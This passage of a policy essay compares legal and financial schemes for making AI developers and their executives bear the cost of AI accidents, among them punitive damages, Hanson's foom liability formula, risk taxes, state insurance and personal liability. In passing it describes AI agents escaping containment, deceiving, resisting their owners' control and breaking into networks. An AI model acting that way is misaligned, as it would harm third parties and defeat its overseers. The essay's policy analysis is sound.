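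His point about regulators is convincing, but errors in the size of awards are more harmful than he suggests. A developer will pay all of an award that is too low but may be unable to pay all of one that is too high, so on average it will pay too little. Jurors who have just heard about a frightening accident may also struggle to judge the risk as it looked before the release.

### The limits on punitive damages

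American law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. The constitutional right to due process also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in ordinary damages, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. The punitive award for the break-in is 100 times the ordinary damages, and the one in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times.

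Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the actual loss was only $19,000. An oil and gas company had made a baseless claim to another company's drilling rights, and the main opinion took into account the millions of dollars the scheme had put at stake. A passage quoted in Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* compares this to a man who fires into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

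But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the company that sued stood to lose the millions itself. In 2007 the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe.

Weil thinks judges are unlikely to make the necessary changes themselves. He would rather have legislators remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and thinks a statute might satisfy due process by warning companies in advance. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey supports part of this argument in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, where she treats the court's ratios as guidelines that should accommodate a state's legitimate reasons for awarding punitive damages. A statute that names deterrence as its purpose would therefore have a better chance of satisfying due process,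 but the 2007 ruling would remain a serious problem.

### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson thinks this is less likely than many others do, and wanted a policy that would help if they were right and cost little if they were wrong. A developer whose system harmed someone would owe, regardless of fault,

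D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm. Legislators would choose the fixed amount M and the multiplier F. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, resistance to the owner's control, and theft of other people's property.

Suppose legislators set M at $10 million and F at 3. If a break-in does $10 million of damage, the system is probably an agent that has a wide range of tasks and has stolen something, so N is 3 and the developer owes $540 million. If the court also finds the monitoring negligent, N is 4 and the developer owes $1.62 billion. With a 1% chance of a break-in, the developer's expected payment is $5.4 million in the first case and $16.2 million in the second, but the right figure is about $10 million.

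Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and under his formula they would not have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Legislators would have to consider those odds instead when choosing M and F. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, gives every condition the same weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. The formula is also a poor fit for misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist design a virus might meet only one or two of the conditions.

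Hanson later added that the victims should receive little more than their losses, and that the rest should go to a much broader group. This is fairer than giving the whole sum to the company whose network the agent happened to enter, because the catastrophe threatened everyone. Weil has similarly suggested paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

### Taxing the risk

A government could tax the risk itself instead of waiting for an accident. In the example, the developer would pay $10 million when it released the agent. If the safeguard reduced the tax to $5 million, the developer would buy it, whether or not small accidents were likely.

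Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments. But Faivre and Cen regard the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative, and warn that taxing something easier to measure can set the wrong price. Suppose two developers' systems used the same amount of computing power, but one carries an expected loss of $2 million and the other $18 million. A tax on computing power that raised the combined $20 million would charge each developer $10 million, and neither could lower its bill by making its system safer.

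Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, considers the main difference between AI and climate change to be how much the harm depends on its source. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. He argues that if officials could measure each system's risk accurately before release, they could simply decide whether to allow it. A tax would still have an advantage, because the developer usually knows better than officials how much the release is worth.

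### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's 2024 plan combines a tax with a government promise to cover disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a regular survey how likely those disasters are.

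To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn more. If 40% of experts say that a disaster has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, but the group predicted that only 20% would say so, those who did receive a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so each can expect the group to underestimate how common that view is. Honesty is then the best strategy as long as most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so officials could leave out a developer's answers when setting its own fee.

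The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

The survey gives officials knowledge they lack without requiring companies to reveal their secrets. But Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. A careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount, which is close to the flaw he found in the old nuclear fees. To avoid this, officials would have to ask about individual developers' precautions. Trout also acknowledges that a government could not keep its promise to pay after an existential catastrophe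 either, so for such risks the fee is purely a tax.

The table compares the schemes for the same agent, which has a 1% chance of a $10 million break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Scheme | What the developer pays | What the authorities need to know | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $10 million | The harm done | After a break-in |
| Weil's punitive damages | $1.01 billion, including ordinary damages | The harm done, the chances of both events, and how far the same precautions reduce both | After a break-in, or earlier through insurance premiums |
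| Hanson's foom liability | $540 million or $1.62 billion | The harm done, and which of the eight conditions contributed | After a break-in, or earlier through insurance premiums |
| Risk tax | $10 million, if officials set it correctly | The risk of each system | At release |
| Trout's state insurer | $10 million, if the experts are right | The size of each disaster, the experts' estimates and the computing power used | At each training run |

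Only the tax and Trout's fee guarantee that those who hope to profit pay before any harm occurs, which matters most for the largest risks. At $10 million per life, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. Under Weil's proposal, recovering that $80 billion through a smaller accident with a 1% chance of happening would require an $8 trillion award. No developer could pay that, so a developer not required to carry insurance might go ahead anyway. A government that demanded the $80 billion in advance would stop almost every developer from starting.

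## Personal consequences for executives and controlling owners

The schemes so far all make the company pay, but the people inside it who decide whether to release a model or keep a test running may lose very little when it does. Holding a senior post is not enough to make an executive liable, but a victim can sue one who personally committed or directed a wrong. Kentucky, for example, has sued Character.AI's founders along with the company.

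Companies also protect their leaders. Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies. It lets a company pay the legal costs and damages of directors and officers sued by outsiders, if they acted in good faith. The company can also buy them insurance, even for losses it could not legally cover itself.

### An executive's payoff

Paying executives in shares adds to the problem. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argued in *Regulating Bankers’ Pay* that bank executives paid this way expect part of any gain but do not bear losses that fall on people other than shareholders. At an AI company, those people include third parties.

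Suppose an executive owns 1% of a developer worth $10 billion. Releasing a model without further testing has a 95% chance of adding $1 billion to the company's value and a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $40 billion in damage. The accident would bankrupt the company, and the victims would collect at most $10 billion.

| | If all goes well (95%) | If the accident happens (5%) | Average |
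|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | +$10 million | −$100 million | +$4.5 million |
| All shareholders, including the executive | +$1 billion | −$10 billion | +$450 million |
| Third parties, after compensation | $0 | −$30 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Everyone together | +$1 billion | −$40 billion | −$1.05 billion |

The executive gains on average from a release that costs everyone together more than $1 billion. If the executive held options to buy 1% of the shares at today's price instead of the shares themselves, they would lose nothing in the accident and gain $9.5 million on average. An executive who holds the shares would refuse the release only if the accident cost them personally more than $90 million on top of the loss on their shares.

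Executives who sell shares over the years lose less if their company later fails. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers received before both investment banks collapsed in 2008. From 2000 on, the Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Nobody recovered the bonuses, and both teams came out well ahead.

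Pay may not have caused the risk-taking that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives generally kept their shares and lost heavily in the crisis, which suggests that many had misjudged the danger. Personal penalties are less effective against sincere mistakes than against bad incentives.

### Directors' duty of oversight

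Under Delaware's Caremark rule, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable for damages if they fail to oversee their company. Shareholders have to prove more than carelessness. They have to show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or that they knowingly ignored its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

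Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it, and a judge let the claim proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf. Such a settlement helps victims only if the company could not otherwise afford to compensate them.

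A shareholder would have a weak claim against OpenAI's directors on the known facts of the July incident, because staff on call handled the June alert. The shareholder would have to show that the board had no way to learn about escaped agents, or knew about them and did nothing. Directors of AI companies will find it harder to plead ignorance after the next escape.

Delaware judges are also more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring lawbreaking than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009, one judge dismissed most of a lawsuit accusing Citigroup's directors of missing signs of the mortgage crisis. A law requiring developers to contain dangerous tests would therefore strengthen shareholders' claims as well as regulators' powers.

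### Named managers

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes it harder for leaders to blame one another. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior jobs, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

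In 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready. That sum would hardly affect the executive in the table, but a ban from the industry might.

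An AI version could require each developer to name one executive responsible for containing tests and another for responding to incidents. At OpenAI, the executive responsible for containment would have had to show that an alert like the one in June would reach someone with the authority and knowledge to stop the test.

The evidence that the British regime works is weak. In the banking regulator's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms may hesitate to criticise their supervisor's rules. The evaluation did not compare similar banks with and without the regime.

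### Deferred pay, clawback and debt

A company can hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if things go wrong. Clawback recovers money that the executive has already received. The Cato Institute describes a proposal by Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried to stop managers from cashing in shares for some years, and a stricter one by Roberta Romano to make them wait until some time after they retire.

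In the example, losing $20 million of deferred pay would only reduce the executive's average gain from the early release from $4.5 million to $3.5 million. Losing $100 million would turn the gain into a loss. Penalties on this scale are possible. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay.

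What must be proved to recover an executive's pay depends on the contract or the law. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts, even if the executive was not at fault, and forbid them to reimburse the executive. This rule applies to Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. But it would not apply if one of Anthropic's AI agents destroyed a hospital's records and the accounts were correct. A developer could add a clause that allows bonuses to be recovered after serious harm to outsiders. The board would normally enforce the clause, but directors may be reluctant to punish a colleague, so a regulator should be able to compel them to enforce it.

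Merely delaying pay can backfire. The economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper had about 200 Indian loan officers judge real loan applications under different pay schemes. Rewards for good decisions made the officers examine applications more carefully, but paying the rewards three months later weakened this effect. Deferring an executive's pay helps when the executive can lose the money.

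Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna studied Britain's 2010 pay code, which made banks defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses. Compared with firms outside the code, British banks became less risky, but more of their chief executives left than expected. The code changed several features of pay at once, so deferral may not be the only cause of the drop in risk.

Bebchuk and Spamann would also change what the pay depends on. Under their proposal, described in a Taipei Times op-ed (2010), a bank executive would receive a percentage of the combined value of the bank's common shares, preferred shares and bonds, instead of a percentage of the common shares alone. The pay would fall automatically when lenders' losses reduce the value of the bonds, so nobody would have to prove misconduct.

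Suppose the developer in the example also has $5 billion of bonds, and the executive's $100 million is a stake of two-thirds of 1% in the shares and bonds combined. Success now brings the executive only $6.7 million, while an accident that wipes out both still costs $100 million. The average gain falls to about $1.3 million, so the executive still prefers the early release. The bonds' value reflects only lenders' losses, but victims' losses can be far larger. A developer could get closer to the right incentive by paying executives partly in notes that lose value as its systems harm outsiders.

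### Criminal liability

Prosecutors must prove criminal cases beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, they must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. The Hawley–Murphy bill would relax that requirement for developers whose AI agents hack.

American food and drug law requires prosecutors to prove less. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He was fined $250, but the same rule can lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella, although the men said they had not known about the contamination.

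The threat of prison can deter executives who are rich enough not to care about a fine or who can't afford to pay one. But a rule like the one in United States v. Park suits dangers that managers know how to control, such as rats in a warehouse. For AI, it would be fairer to punish executives for breaching specific duties, such as the duty to report an escaped agent, than for every failure of a technology that nobody can yet make reliably safe.

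### When bankers' own wealth was at stake

The best evidence that personal exposure makes managers more careful comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of marital property law and New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the traditional rule, a husband gained control of most of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property, but only in marriages that began after the laws passed.

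When a banker and his wife had each brought $10,000 to their marriage, creditors could pursue up to $20,000 if the couple had married earlier, but only his $10,000 if they had married later. Two bankers could therefore run similar banks in the same town with very different amounts at stake.

Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more loans that were risky or fraudulent. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. That pattern is harder to explain by age, though bankers who married later were probably younger, and youth alone might have made them bolder.

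The result is encouraging for personal liability, but bank failures were a familiar danger that managers could influence through ordinary lending decisions. AI executives may know less about which precautions would prevent an accident. The bankers also risked family wealth that no insurer would replace, so a penalty that insurance covers should have a much weaker effect.

### Who controls Anthropic

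Anthropic's seven co-founders control it through a single Class F share that has no financial value. The share belongs to a company they own and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders can name a confidential, ranked list of successors, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

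If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

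Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they neither gain from a hasty release nor lose if one injures outsiders. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could replace directors who ignored warnings but could not stop a test themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

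The founders' shares expose them to far greater losses. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, roughly 1.3% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. The table uses the offering price of $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

| One founder's position | Value of shares | Founder's part if Anthropic pays $10 billion in damages | Founder's part if outsiders bear the $10 billion |
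|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $19.9 billion | $133 million | $0 |
| After giving away 80% | $4 billion | $27 million | $0 |
| After giving away 98% | $0.4 billion | $2.7 million | $0 |

A founder with $20 billion in Anthropic shares has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy the company. The founder has much less reason to avoid one that the company would survive and whose victims could not make it pay, although customers might still leave.

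The pledge reduces this exposure while leaving the founders' votes intact, but it also reduces their gain from taking risks. If the executive in the earlier example gave away 80% of their shares, the average gain from the early release would fall to $0.9 million, and a personal penalty of just over $18 million would be enough to prevent it, instead of $90 million.

The pledged money is meant for charity, not for people harmed by Anthropic's systems. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges, worth $112 billion at the offering price, as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders could instead promise part of the money to future victims. They would have to sell those shares before an accident happened, because an accident that left victims unpaid could also make the shares worthless. They cannot sell most of their shares for up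 to a year after the offering.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. This duty lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it gives injured outsiders no right to sue them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce it, and shareholders of a listed company must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Experts told the Associated Press that the structure leaves Anthropic wide leeway to judge its own public benefit (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

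### Scapegoats, resignations and secrets

Personal liability can fall on the wrong person. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees, many of them junior, over unauthorised accounts before its chief executive lost his job. An AI company could blame an engineer who misread an alert. Making a named senior manager responsible in advance makes this harder, if the manager has the budget and authority to fix the problem. A head of safety who can only advise against a release should not be held responsible for it.

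Critics also worry that cautious people will refuse these jobs and leave them to the reckless. The departures of British bank chiefs after the pay code are consistent with this, although nobody knows whether those who left were the more cautious ones. A "reasonable steps" standard reduces this danger, because a manager who documents the risks, demands precautions and stops a test when necessary has a good defence. Strict personal liability for every accident would not give careful managers that defence.

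Concealment is the most serious problem, because someone who faces ruin over an accident has a reason to hide it. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and kept the breach from federal investigators. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, although he had known about the breach.

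American aviation offers a better model. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. AI law could reduce personal penalties for executives who promptly report an escaped agent, and reserve the harshest for those who hide it. The company would still owe the victims full compensation.
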